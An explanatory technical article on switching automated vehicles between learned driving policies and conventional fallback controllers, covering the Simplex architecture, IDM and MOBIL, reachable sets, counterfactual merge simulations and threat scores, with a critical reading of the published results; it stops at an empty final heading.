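# Estimating a learned driving policy's performance on the road and switching to a conventional controller

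## What it means to switch between a learned and a conventional controller

An automated vehicle's controller is the software that turns camera and radar readings into steering, braking and acceleration. A *learned policy* is a controller, usually a neural network, trained on data or through simulated trial and error. A *conventional controller* is one that engineers write out as explicit rules, equations or an optimisation problem. Learned policies adapt better to complicated traffic than conventional controllers, but it is very hard to prove anything about them, while proofs about conventional controllers are generally easier.

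Some vehicles therefore carry both a learned and a conventional controller. NVIDIA describes its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end AI system (one that is learned throughout, from sensor data to driving path) with a classical safety system running in parallel. In the designs discussed here, the learned policy drives by default and a *fallback*, which may be a conventional controller or just a stopping manoeuvre, takes over at certain moments. The hard part is choosing when to switch. One approach computes a *performance estimate* during the drive, a number that predicts how well a policy will do in the present situation, and switches when the estimate is poor. Another determines which physical states the car can still recover from and prevents the policy from leaving them.

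### How a policy learns to drive, and where it fails

Imitation learning trains a network on recordings of a competent driver. Each example pairs the sensor data at one moment with what the driver did next, and training adjusts the network to match the driver's action as closely as possible. The recordings don't include the reason the driver braked, so the network can learn a rule that matches the driver's actions but relies on the wrong cues. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), an open recipe that trains a camera-only policy in under a day on one eight-GPU machine, names two such faults as key challenges. The first is the copycat problem, in which a network scores well by continuing whatever the car was doing, because a driver's next action nearly always resembles the last one. The second is target point bias, in which the network steers for the next navigation point while giving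 too little weight to what the cameras show.

Steering errors can also accumulate when a policy learns by imitation. The recordings mostly show a car near the middle of its lane, because competent drivers keep it there. A small error moves the car to a position with fewer recorded examples, where the policy's next output is a little worse.

Reinforcement learning trains the policy through practice instead of recordings. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives rewards (for progress, say) and penalties (for collisions or harsh braking). Training pushes it towards actions that raise the total, which researchers call the *return*. The policy makes its own mistakes during training and can learn to recover from them, but only in the traffic that the simulator produces. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, write that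 the method is adaptable and performs well but generally still lacks guarantees of safety or stability.

Both kinds of training leave the policy exposed to distribution shift, in which the car encounters something on the road, such as an unfamiliar object, that was not in the training data (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*). The network still produces an output in that case, and it may produce a wrong one with high confidence, as it does under the small malicious image changes that Nesti and colleagues also discuss. The network's own confidence is therefore a poor warning signal, which is a large part of the case for a separate estimate.

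### Two conventional controllers: IDM and MOBIL

The *intelligent driver model* (IDM) decides how hard to accelerate or brake behind another vehicle. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways, and researchers have since used it to drive automated cars as well. Its acceleration is

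dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s_des/s)²], where s_des = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The parameter a is the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable braking rate. The desired gap s_des includes a standstill distance s₀, a time gap T, and a last term that grows when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead. On an empty road, only the first two terms in the bracket matter, and the car settles at v₀.

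Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, give values for a normal driver (a = 1.4 m/s², b = 2 m/s², T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m) and apply them to a car travelling at its desired speed of 50 km/h, 50 m from an amber light. The model treats the light as a stationary vehicle. The desired gap is about 80 m but the actual gap is 50 m, so the car brakes at 1.4 × (80/50)², or about 3.6 m/s². After two seconds, the braking eases to roughly the comfortable 2 m/s².

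Treiber and colleagues call the IDM collision-free because it brakes harder than strictly necessary when stopping in time requires more than the comfortable rate b. It then brakes at about the required rate squared divided by b. If b is 2 m/s², a car that needs to brake at 4 m/s² brakes at 8. But a car that needs 5 m/s² would have to brake at 12.5, and ordinary tyres on a dry road can only manage around 9. A real car using the IDM can therefore still collide with a vehicle that cuts in at close range. The IDM also reacts only to the vehicle directly ahead.

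MOBIL, short for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane changes", handles the sideways decision. It uses the IDM (or a similar model) to calculate what each affected car's acceleration would be with and without the lane change, and then applies two tests. The safety test forbids the change if the new follower would have to brake harder than a limit, about 4 m/s². The incentive test then asks for a worthwhile gain:

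own gain + p · (gain of new follower + gain of old follower) > threshold

The politeness factor p sets how much weight a driver gives to the neighbours' accelerations. A driver with p = 0 considers only their own acceleration, while one with p = 1 gives each neighbour's equal weight. As an invented example, suppose a lane change would raise the driver's acceleration by 0.8 m/s², lower the new follower's by 1.5 and raise the old follower's by 0.1, and that the threshold for changing lanes is 0.2. A driver with p = 0 changes lanes, because 0.8 is above the threshold. A driver with p = 0.5 stays in lane, because the weighted total is only 0.8 + 0.5 × (−1.5 + 0.1) = 0.1.

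All of this depends on the follower braking as the model predicts. Kesting and colleagues say that such models assume rational drivers who avoid collisions, and that the crashes that still occur in simulation have no predictive value.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, combines two algorithms so that the whole system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). It works like a driving-school car with a second set of pedals. The learner drives while the instructor watches, and the instructor brakes when the learner is about to do something that will soon be impossible to correct.

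A system that switches between the two controllers has three parts. The high-performance controller is the learned driving policy, and nobody has to prove anything about it. The high-assurance controller is the conventional one, which is simple and well understood but may be slow. The decision module determines when the conventional controller should take over.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. A fast, unverified routine sorts the data first, and a verified checker confirms that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, a slow but verified routine sorts the data instead. Steering commands are harder to check because there is often no way to tell whether one is correct. Simplex therefore checks whether the simple controller could still handle the situation that the command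 would lead to. Sha's aviation example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, derived from the older 747's, can handle.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two sets of states. Admissible states satisfy every safety constraint now. Recoverable states are the admissible ones from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe from then on. A common switching rule shrinks the recoverable set by at least the farthest the system can move in one time step, and switches to the fallback controller when the state is outside this smaller set.

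Returning control to the learned policy also requires a rule. Without one, the two controllers can alternate rapidly, which may make the system unstable even if it is stable under each controller alone. Jäger and colleagues return control only if the learned policy's predicted next state is safe and a minimum period, the dwell time, has passed since the fallback took over.

The classical design requires a fallback controller that engineers have verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks during operation can replace this verification.

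The dual-control comparison also shows what classical Simplex leaves out. An instructor who knows that his learner is poor at roundabouts holds his foot over the brake well before one. Classical Simplex doesn't use this kind of knowledge. It relies on the state of the car and which situations the fallback can recover from. A gate based on a performance estimate depends entirely on knowing how well the learned policy drives.

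### Reachable sets, operating conditions and safe stops

To decide whether a state is recoverable, a computer needs a definition it can check, and reachable sets supply one. The *forward reachable set* contains every state the car can get to from x₀ within a time T, given limits U on its controls and D on disturbances such as wind or a slippery surface:

F_T(x₀) = { x(t) : 0 ≤ t ≤ T, any controls in U, any disturbances in D }

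The *backward reachable set* runs the question in reverse. It contains every starting state from which the car can get into a chosen goal set G in time, whatever the disturbances do:

B_T(G) = { x₀ : some control in U brings the car into G within T, for all disturbances in D }

The backward set is a good working definition of recoverable if G is "standing still, clear of obstacles" and the car must hit nothing on the way. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car breaks no constraint yet, because it has not hit anything. But braking at 8 m/s², it needs about 125 m to stop, so no controller can prevent the crash.

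Engineers can compute such sets before the drive, but this becomes intractable for complicated systems. The vehicle can instead simulate its fallback from its present state and check that the manoeuvre stays safe and ends somewhere safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation works better when the surroundings change, but relies on a prediction that becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

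The *operational design domain* (ODD) applies on a coarser scale. The standard SAE J3016 defines it as the conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is specifically designed to work. These can include weather, place, time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) treats an ODD as a list of statements that software can test, such as "road type = motorway", "pedestrians = false" and "speed < 60 km/h". Makers can narrow the domain by changing the statements. A car may be in an unrecoverable state while inside its ODD, or in a recoverable state while outside it.

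When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle should reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. It gets there by performing a minimal risk manoeuvre. The remaining risk is not always the lowest possible, because it depends on where the vehicle stops. A car stopped in a live motorway lane is usually in more danger than one on the hard shoulder. Some fallbacks perform such a stop, while others, like the IDM with MOBIL, keep driving in a more predictable way.

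### The gate and its two errors

The *gate* is the rule that picks the driver at each moment. In its simplest form:

use the learned policy if the performance estimate ≥ threshold; otherwise use the fallback

The *execution rate* is the share of time the policy drives. A gate can go wrong by switching away from a policy that would have driven adequately (a *false alarm*) or by staying with one that would not (a *missed alarm*). With the same estimate, raising the threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false alarms, so reducing both requires a better estimate.

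How to weigh false alarms against missed ones depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues describe the F-16's automatic ground-collision system, where one pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and so lose its protection. With lift doors, missed alarms matter more, because a door that reopens needlessly delays people by only a few seconds. In road vehicles, the balance depends on the situation. A needless switch to a cautious controller is a nuisance in a car park, but it may be a hazard on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

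### What a gate can gain

Divide a long drive into short stretches of equal length. Let q be the execution rate, p_L the learned policy's failure rate in the stretches the gate accepts, and p_F the fallback's failure rate in the rest. The failure rate of the whole system is then

q·p_L + (1 − q)·p_F

Suppose, as an invented example, that a learned policy driving alone fails in 100 of 10,000 stretches. A good gate accepts 9,000 of these stretches, in which the policy fails 9 times, and refuses the 1,000 that contain the other 91 failures. The fraction of stretches accepted is then q = 0.9, and the policy's failure rate on them is p_L = 0.001.

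| System (invented numbers) | Calculation | Failures in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | – | 100 |
| Good gate, weak fallback (p_F = 0.08) | 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.08 | 89 |
| Good gate, strong fallback (p_F = 0.01) | 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 | 19 |

The gate found 91 of the 100 failures but, with the weak fallback, prevented a net 11. Even if it had found all 100 at the same execution rate, the system would still have failed 80 times. The benefit of switching depends on the difference between the two controllers' failure rates in the refused stretches, here 9.1% for the policy and 8% for the fallback, and switching does harm if the fallback's rate is higher.

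A fallback's record in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to p_F, because the gate hands over the difficult stretches, often when the car is already close to danger. Any failure that the handover itself causes also counts toward p_F. The three quantities can't be set independently, because a higher threshold lowers q, usually lowers p_L, and changes the mix of situations that determines p_F.

### An estimate during the drive and a test before release

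Testing before release measures how a policy performs across a collection of situations. KE:SAI's recipe, for example, evaluates a trained policy on six driving benchmarks. Manufacturers do the same on a larger scale. Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that European partners are using NVIDIA's Halos Safe to combine test results and fleet data into safety evidence that regulators can trace. This evidence can justify putting a vehicle on the road, but it cannot identify the moment in a particular drive, such as a merge, when the policy is about to fail.

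A performance estimate applies only to that merge. The car must compute it within a fraction of a second from the available sensor data, and nobody knows at the time whether it is right. Developers must therefore test the estimator as well as the fallback before release. Those tests provide the figures for q, p_L and p_F, which are reliable only to the extent that the test situations resemble the roads on which the car will drive.

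## Simulating what other cars might do before a motorway merge

A car joining a motorway has to fit into a gap between drivers whose intentions it cannot observe. A learned policy may merge safely if the driver behind slows down but crash if that driver closes the gap, and the car's sensors give little warning of which will happen.

In *Using Counterfactual Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, Hart and Knoll (2020) simulate the merge during the drive. The car copies the surrounding traffic into a simulator, changes how other drivers behave, and lets the learned policy attempt the merge in each copy. The performance estimate is the share of copies that end in a crash. Later that year, they rewrote the paper as *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving* for a workshop at the robotics conference IROS, and changed how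 the copies are built. The two versions' results differ a good deal, so they are named separately here. In the original, the random-driver version, every other car gets a random driving style. In the rewrite, the fixed-acceleration version, one car at a time gets a set acceleration.

Hart's doctoral thesis, *Learning, Evaluating and Optimizing Behavior Policies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), proposes using the method as the decision rule of a Simplex architecture. Hart expects it to interfere less than rules based on reachable sets, which in dense traffic allow for so many possible movements that the fallback takes over too early and too often.

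### From the present traffic to a collision rate

The simulator represents traffic as a list of vehicles with their positions, speeds and headings, so copying it is easy. In an unaltered copy, every other car follows an assumed behaviour, such as the IDM. The fixed-acceleration version takes one of the K cars nearest to the merging car and replaces its behaviour with one of M fixed alternatives. Hart and Knoll used three alternatives: braking at 2 m/s², holding a constant speed, and accelerating at 2 m/s². Doing this for every nearby car and every alternative produces K × M counterfactual worlds.

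The learned policy drives the merging car in all of them, and it can respond to the altered car as it would on the road. Each simulation runs for a fixed time. Let C(i, j) be 1 if the merging car collides in the world where car i has behaviour j, and 0 if it does not. The estimate is the average:

P_C = (1 / (K·M)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ C(i, j), with i from 1 to K and j from 1 to M

The gate compares it with a threshold:

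use the learned policy if P_C ≤ ρ_max; otherwise use the fallback

(The sums that Hart and Knoll print run one index too far, which the formula above corrects.)

In an invented example, K = 4, M = 3, and the policy is about to pull in between car 1 and car 2.

| Altered car | Brakes | Constant speed | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, ahead of the gap | no collision | no collision | no collision |
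| Car 2, behind the gap | no collision | no collision | **collision** |
| Car 3, ahead in the merging lane | no collision | no collision | no collision |
| Car 4, behind in the merging lane | no collision | no collision | no collision |

One collision in twelve worlds gives P_C = 1/12, or about 0.083. The policy may merge if ρ_max is 0.1, but not if it is 0.05 or 0.

P_C gives all twelve worlds the same weight, however likely each one is, so it isn't the probability of a crash. If the driver of car 2 always closes up on merging traffic, the chance of a crash is close to 1, but P_C is still 0.083. Hart and Knoll suggest, as future work, giving more weight to worlds that resemble the actual one.

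### The result with fixed accelerations

Hart and Knoll trained their policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that favours varied actions as well as a high return, so that the policy explores several ways of reaching its goal. They trained and tested it in BARK, a traffic simulator that Hart co-founded. They simulated each counterfactual world for one second and ran 250 episodes for each value of ρ_max.

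On its own, the policy reached its goal in 32% of episodes, collided in 48%, and did neither in the other 20%. With ρ_max = 0, the policy drove 76% of the time, and the car reached its goal in 99.8% of episodes and never collided.

The fall from 48% to zero is far too large to be luck, but 250 episodes without a collision don't establish that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no collisions is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1.2%. The upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore about one collision in 84 merges. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 episodes without a collision. The success rate is also slightly odd, because 250 episodes can give 99.6% or 100% but nothing in between. It would fit 499 successes in 500, so Hart and Knoll may have pooled several runs.

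They do not state how often the car repeats the check. If the gate decided only once per episode and gave the policy 76% of the episodes, the policy could succeed in at most the 32% that it manages alone, and the fallback in at most the remaining 24%. The combined success rate would then be at most 56%, far below 99.8%. So the gate must have checked repeatedly and passed control back and forth within an episode, provided that "success" means the same thing in both the 32% and 99.8% figures. Hart's thesis describes a check at every time step, which is every 0.2 seconds in its simulations.

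It is harder to work out which controller is the fallback, because Hart and Knoll name the IDM in one place and MOBIL in another. The IDM cannot change lanes, so if it is the fallback, the learned policy must have completed the merges itself. If the fallback is MOBIL, it may have done much of the merging, and might have done just as well without the learned policy. Hart and Knoll do not report a run of the fallback alone, so nobody can say how much of the 99.8% is due to the gate.

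### The result with random drivers

In the random-driver version, the other cars in a world all follow the IDM, but each has its own time gap, drawn at random between 1 and 5 seconds, so some drivers follow closely and others hang back. The simulation runs until the merging car reaches its goal or collides, or until 12 seconds have passed.

This gate requires the collision rate across the worlds to be no higher than ρ_max and the success rate to reach a minimum, which Hart and Knoll set at 50%. The success requirement rules out a policy that avoids collisions by never merging. The fixed-acceleration version tests only the collision rate, and a one-second simulation would rarely be long enough to show whether a merge succeeds.

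| | Random-driver version | Fixed-acceleration version |
|---|---|---|
| Altered in each world | All other cars | One nearby car |
| Simulated time | Up to 12 s | 1 s |
| Policy alone: reached goal | 82.6% | 32% |
| Policy alone: collided | 17.6% | 48% |
| Threshold ρ_max | 0.025, with 40 worlds | 0 |
| With the gate: reached goal | 62.5% | 99.8% |
| With the gate: collided | 0% | 0% |

With random drivers, the gate eliminated collisions but also lowered the rate of successful merges by about 20 percentage points, because the fallback keeps the car in its lane under the IDM and so never reaches the goal. Hart and Knoll count these refused episodes as collision-free "by definition", so the evidence for zero collisions comes only from episodes in which the policy drove. The policy must have driven in at least 625 of the 1,000 scenarios to reach the goal as often as it did. Zero collisions in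 625 episodes is still consistent with a collision rate of about 0.5%.

With 40 worlds, a threshold of 0.025 also lets the gate accept a policy that crashes in one of them, because 0.025 is one in 40. Because the worlds are sampled at random, the gate can also accept a riskier policy by chance. If a policy would crash with 10% of random sets of drivers in a given situation, 40 draws contain at most one crash about 8% of the time, and the gate accepts it. If it would crash with 2% of them, the gate accepts it about 81% of the time. More worlds make the estimate more precise, as Hart and Knoll found when they varied the number, but each one takes computing time, and a moving car has little to spare. In the thesis, Hart gives this as the reason for using a short fixed list of behaviours, and concedes that such a list can leave out something nobody thought of.

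### The influence heatmap

The same simulations can also show which cars affect which. First, the simulator runs the traffic with nobody's behaviour altered and records where every car goes. It then alters car i and measures how far car k departs from its recorded course. The influence of car i on car k is the average departure over the M behaviours:

influence of i on k = (1/M) · Σⱼ ‖ course of k when i has behaviour j − course of k in the unaltered world ‖

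If car k departs by 3 units when car i brakes, by 0 when it holds its speed and by 1.5 when it accelerates, the influence is 1.5. The heatmap plots these values in a grid, with a row for each altered car and a column for each affected one. In one merge in Hart's thesis, the dark squares show the merging car responding to cars 1 and 2, and car 2 responding strongly to car 3.

The heatmap measures how much a car's movement changes, not how dangerous the situation is. A policy that slows smoothly for a braking neighbour gets a high value, while one that does not react gets zero. Hart points out that the zero may be more worrying, because a policy that does not react to a car right beside it may have failed to take it into account. The gate only counts collisions, so it does not use this information. *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (2023) applies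 a related idea to human drivers, using simulated alternatives to work out whose decisions influenced whose.

### How far ahead one second reaches

An acceleration of 2 m/s² moves a car ½ × 2 × 1² = 1 metre from its constant-speed position in one second. The braking and accelerating versions of a car end up 2 metres apart, less than half a car's length. With ρ_max = 0, the gate in effect checks whether the policy will hit something within the next second, allowing for about a metre of variation in other cars' positions. This is useful, but a merge takes several seconds. After four seconds, the same acceleration moves a car 16 metres from its constant-speed position, which can close a gap entirely.

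If a gate predicts collisions only one second ahead, the fallback must be able to avoid a collision that is one second away. Suppose the merging car is closing on the car ahead at Δv and will hit it in one second. The gap is then Δv × 1 s, and braking at b removes the speed difference within a distance of Δv²/(2b). Braking is therefore enough only if Δv is at most 2b × 1 s, or 16 m/s for hard braking at 8 m/s². In the dense traffic of Hart's thesis, where cars start out at 9 to 11 m/s, the speed differences are much smaller and there is more than enough time to brake. But a car travelling at 110 km/h closes on a queue moving at 40 km/h at about 19 m/s, and by the time this gate reacts, it is too late to avoid a collision by braking.

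Braking may not help either when a car is approaching from behind in the target lane, and it can make a collision with that car more likely if the merging car is already halfway across the line.

The fixed behaviours limit how long the simulation can usefully run, because a car with a set acceleration does not react to anything. In Hart's thesis, cars start 7 to 12 metres apart. If two cars start at the same speed and the one behind accelerates at 2 m/s² while the one in front holds its speed, a 7-metre gap closes in about 2.6 seconds and a 12-metre gap in about 3.5. The rear car then hits the car in front, where most drivers would have braked. Hart reports that such cars tend to collide in longer simulations, and each collision can cause a false alarm when the car in front is the merging car.

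Hart also tried replacement drivers who react. They follow the IDM with time gaps of 1.2, 0.9 or 0.6 seconds, so even the aggressive ones brake for a car in front of them. This permits longer simulations but introduces the opposite error. The IDM can brake harder than real tyres allow, so a forecast full of IDM drivers can make a reckless merge look safe. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for training driving policies, uses a compromise in which nearby cars briefly continue as they were, then ease off the accelerator and brake.

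### Averages and combinations

The average can be low even when one world is very dangerous, because the many harmless worlds dilute it. In the twelve-world example, a threshold of 0.1 permits a merge that is certain to end in a crash if car 2 accelerates. Including more distant cars makes this worse. With K = 8 and the same single collision, P_C falls to 1/24, although the danger from car 2 is unchanged.

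This problem disappears at ρ_max = 0, because an average of zero means no collision in any world. Hart and Knoll's best result therefore comes from a worst-case rule and is little evidence of how well the averaging works. In a thesis, Hart also replaces the average, using the smallest distance between the merging car and any other object across all the worlds. Hart suggests letting the policy drive if that distance stays above a safety margin. This measure also captures near misses, which count as zero in P_C. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise rejects a command if any predicted future state is unsafe or makes the trip impossible to complete, and its fallback then slows down and follows the lane. But under any such rule, one far-fetched world can stop the car from merging.

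Even a worst-case rule covers only the worlds in the list, and the fixed-acceleration version alters one car at a time. Suppose the gap is 30 metres and the merge takes four seconds. If the car in front brakes at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by 16 metres, and the remaining 14 metres are enough for a car. The same is true if only the car behind accelerates at the same rate. If both happen, the gap closes before the merge ends, because together they would shrink it by 32 metres. No world in the list contains that combination. Including every combination would take Mᴷ worlds instead of K × M, which is 81 instead of 12 for four cars and three behaviours, and 729 instead of 18 for six cars. The random-driver version includes some combinations, but only those it happens to draw.

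The list also leaves out lane changes and emergency braking, which is about four times as hard as 2 m/s². Omitting lane changes is strange, since Hart introduces the method by asking whether a policy would have been collision-free "if the other vehicle had changed lanes". Other methods delete a road user from the simulation or search for the smallest change in behaviour that causes a crash. Reachable sets allow for everything a driver could do within stated limits.

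### One simulator for the forecast and the test

Hart and Knoll used BARK both to produce the forecasts and to simulate the traffic in which they tested them, so the copied cars started in exactly the right places. In the random-driver version, the drivers in the forecasts also came from the same pool as the drivers in the test. A real car has to estimate positions from its sensors, and an error of half a metre is half the distance that the altered behaviours produce in a second. It also has to guess how real people drive. The experiment shows that the gate works when the simulator is nearly perfect, but not how quickly the gate gets worse as the simulator becomes less accurate.

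Road tests could fill in only part of this. They would expose a missed alarm if the gate let the policy drive and the car crashed, but they can't identify false alarms, because once the gate switches to the fallback, nobody finds out whether the policy would have coped. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) addresses the same limit, that real driving records only one outcome per episode. It runs the same world several times in CARLA, another driving simulator, with a different action by the car each time, and uses the recordings as the correct answers for checking a forecasting model, though again only against simulated traffic.

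A *world model*, a network that learns from recordings to generate what happens next, might replace hand-written rules such as the IDM and make the forecasts more like real traffic. But *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two such models, Vista and GEM, on videos that all end in a collision, starting the prediction at four moments before impact, with 100 scenes for each. Both models predicted more of the collisions as the impact came closer, but even half a second before it they missed most of those a faithful model should have predicted. They tended to generate a harmless continuation instead of the crash. A gate that relied on them would calculate a P_C close to zero in the situations where it should switch. Other learned simulators may not share this fault, since a third model, NWM, predicted the crash in both of the examples shown, one from the side and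 one from behind.

The random-driver version also assumes, without testing, that the fallback never collides. But in the dense merge in Hart's thesis, some starting positions make a collision unavoidable if the car ahead brakes fully, even with an emergency manoeuvre. Hart also concedes that bringing the car to a safe state after the gate has rejected the policy is "non-trivial" in complex traffic. In the failure-rate formula, these experiments measure q and give some idea of p_L, but they either leave p_F unmeasured or set it to zero.

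### Work since 2020

Nobody appears to have published a replication of either experiment. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, describes the method but does not test it. The only direct extension seems to be Hart's own thesis, which adds a check at every time step, a minimum distance and drivers who react. The thesis demonstrates these additions on single traffic situations, in which the policy coped with every counterfactual world. It cites the 2020 paper for evidence that the gate reduces collisions.

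In the thesis, Hart trained several networks on a dense merge and tested each in 2,000 episodes without a gate. A small conventional network reached its goal in 39.7% of them and collided in the rest. A large graph neural network, which represents the cars as linked points and passes information between them, reached its goal in 98.1% and collided in 1.9%. The traffic differed from that in the 2020 paper, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, improving the policy achieved most of what adding the gate to a bad policy had achieved in that paper, which bears on whether the gate is worth having.

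The better policy would also be a much harder test for the gate. It crashed about 38 times in 2,000 episodes, and a useful gate would have to identify those 38 without refusing hundreds of safe merges. With a policy that crashes in half its episodes, almost any reason for switching away from it is a good one. A gate might still help the better policy by detecting changes in the traffic. When Hart shortened the other drivers' time gaps by 40%, the graph network's success rate fell by only a few percentage points, but at 60% its performance fell considerably. Hart did not report a run with the gate switched on.

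More recent work mostly uses counterfactual worlds during training rather than during the drive. CRAFT simulates several candidate manoeuvres from the same moment and uses their returns to improve the policy. *CounterPlay* (2026) restarts a simulation from a saved moment and reruns the policy in a more cautious or more aggressive style, while the other cars react. Both vary the learned policy's behaviour, whereas Hart and Knoll vary that of the other drivers. CounterPlay also keeps each simulation running after the car has finished its task, to see what happens to the other vehicles. Hart and Knoll's random-driver version records only collisions that involve the merging car, so a merge that makes two other drivers crash into each other counts as a success.

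## Measuring how much each road user threatens the car

A collision rate can show that a merge is risky but not which driver makes it risky, and Hart and Knoll's heatmap shows only how much cars move. *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2022) presents a more direct measure of threat. The method deletes one road user from a model of the scene and counts how many more places the car could then safely reach. This gives each road user a *safety threat indicator*, a score between 0 and 1. Another method keeps everybody in the scene and looks for the smallest mistake by another driver that would cause a crash.

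### Counting the ways out

Jha and colleagues divide the road ahead into cells 5 metres long and one lane wide. A path planner works out which cells the car can reach within a set time without hitting anyone. Let R be the number of reachable cells with everybody present, R₋ᵢ the number with road user i deleted, and R₀ the number on an empty road. Then

score of road user i = (R₋ᵢ − R) / R₀

combined score of the scene = (R₀ − R) / R₀

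In their example, one car cuts in from the left while another drives straight on in the right-hand lane.

| Scene | Reachable cells | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 12 | – |
| Both cars present | 3 | combined: 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Without the car cutting in | 11 | that car: 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Without the car on the right | 4 | that car: 1/12 = 0.08 |

The two individual scores add up to the combined score in this example, but they often don't. In a motorway scene from Argoverse, a collection of recordings of real traffic, two cars in the next lane scored only 0.19 and 0.063, while their combined score was 0.625. Deleting either car freed little space because the other still blocked the lane. In the extreme case, two cars that block the same cells both score zero. Ranking road users by their individual scores can therefore miss a threat that two of them create together.

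The calculation assumes that each remaining road user follows a single predicted path and does not misbehave, so the score measures how little room the car has rather than how likely a crash is. In another Argoverse scene, an oversized vehicle that partly overlapped the car's lane scored 0.69, although its driver did not intend to move over.

### From the score to the brakes

If the car switched to a fallback whenever the combined score reached 0.9, it would switch in 4.75% of the scenes in Argoverse, or about one in 21, even though those scenes are recordings of ordinary driving under human supervision.

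Jha and colleagues instead train a second network, the mitigation controller, by reinforcement learning. Its reward is a weighted sum:

reward = α₀ · (1 − combined score) + α₁ · progress along the route + α₂ · penalty for stepping in

They also allow further terms, such as comfort. The controller learns to act early enough to keep escape routes open, but not so often that the penalties outweigh the benefit. During the drive, it receives camera images and chooses either "no operation" or an action, such as emergency braking, that overrides the driving policy's command.

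The car therefore doesn't compute the score on the road. This saves a lot of time, but unlike the score, the controller's output doesn't identify which road user made the car brake. The arrangement also differs from a Simplex architecture because a single learned network, which nobody has verified, serves as both the gate and the fallback.

### The 70% reduction and the later version

The reported reduction in crashes of more than 70% comes from tests of one manoeuvre in the CARLA simulator, in which a car approaches from behind in the next lane, overtakes and cuts in sharply. Jha and colleagues produced 1,000 variations by changing factors such as the speed, distance and angle of the cut-in. They trained the controller for 100 episodes on a single variation with mid-range values, then tested it on all 1,000. The driving policy, a camera-based network called LBC, crashed in 565 variations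 on its own and in 128 with the controller, a reduction of 77%.

*iPrism*, a 2024 version by Cui, Jha and colleagues, replaced the cell count with the volume of the car's reachable set and added more kinds of hazard. They again trained on one scenario of each kind and tested on all scenarios of that kind. The last two columns below show results for a controller trained without the score in its reward and for conventional emergency braking based on time to collision.

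| Hazard (1,000 scenarios each) | Crashes, LBC alone | Crashes with controller | Prevented | Prevented, trained without score | Prevented, conventional braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in from behind | 519 | 267 | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| Cut-in from ahead | 170 | 3 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Car ahead slows to a stop | 118 | 15 | 87% | 86% | 92% |
| Car behind fails to slow | 770 | 488 | 37% | – | – |

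The comparison with the controller trained without the score is the best evidence that the score is useful. The score made almost no difference when the car ahead slowed down, where conventional braking did slightly better than either network. It helped greatly in the cut-ins, because the controller trained without it tended to act too early or too late. Conventional braking failed in the cut-ins because it considers only vehicles already in the car's path. In the last row, the controller could also accelerate, and some of those crashes were unavoidable even at full acceleration.

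The cut-in from behind resembles the manoeuvre in the 2022 experiment, yet the share of crashes prevented fell from 77% to 49%. A second driving policy, RIP, crashed in 478 of 1,000 scenarios in both papers, which suggests the scenarios were much the same. The 77% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the method works in general. Moving the manoeuvre to a roundabout had a larger effect. The controller prevented 86% of RIP's crashes in the ordinary cut-ins but only 19% in the roundabout version, where it reduced crashes from 843 to 686.

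Cui and colleagues also report that the score gives 3.69 seconds of warning before a crash, compared with 0.83 seconds for time to collision. This comparison favors the score because they calculated it from the paths the other cars later took, which no vehicle can know in advance, and counted any value above zero as a warning. The median combined score in Argoverse was 0.09, so ordinary traffic would trigger the warning much of the time. Comparing when each controller first acted is fairer, because the network had only camera images in that test. It acted before conventional braking by 0.57 seconds when a car cut in from behind, 3.73 seconds when one cut in from ahead, and 1.32 seconds when the car ahead slowed.

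Every test scenario contained a hazard, so the crash counts don't show how often the controller would brake needlessly on a normal journey. The experiments show fewer failures overall, but the execution rate q in the failure-rate formula remains unknown.

### The smallest mistake that causes a crash

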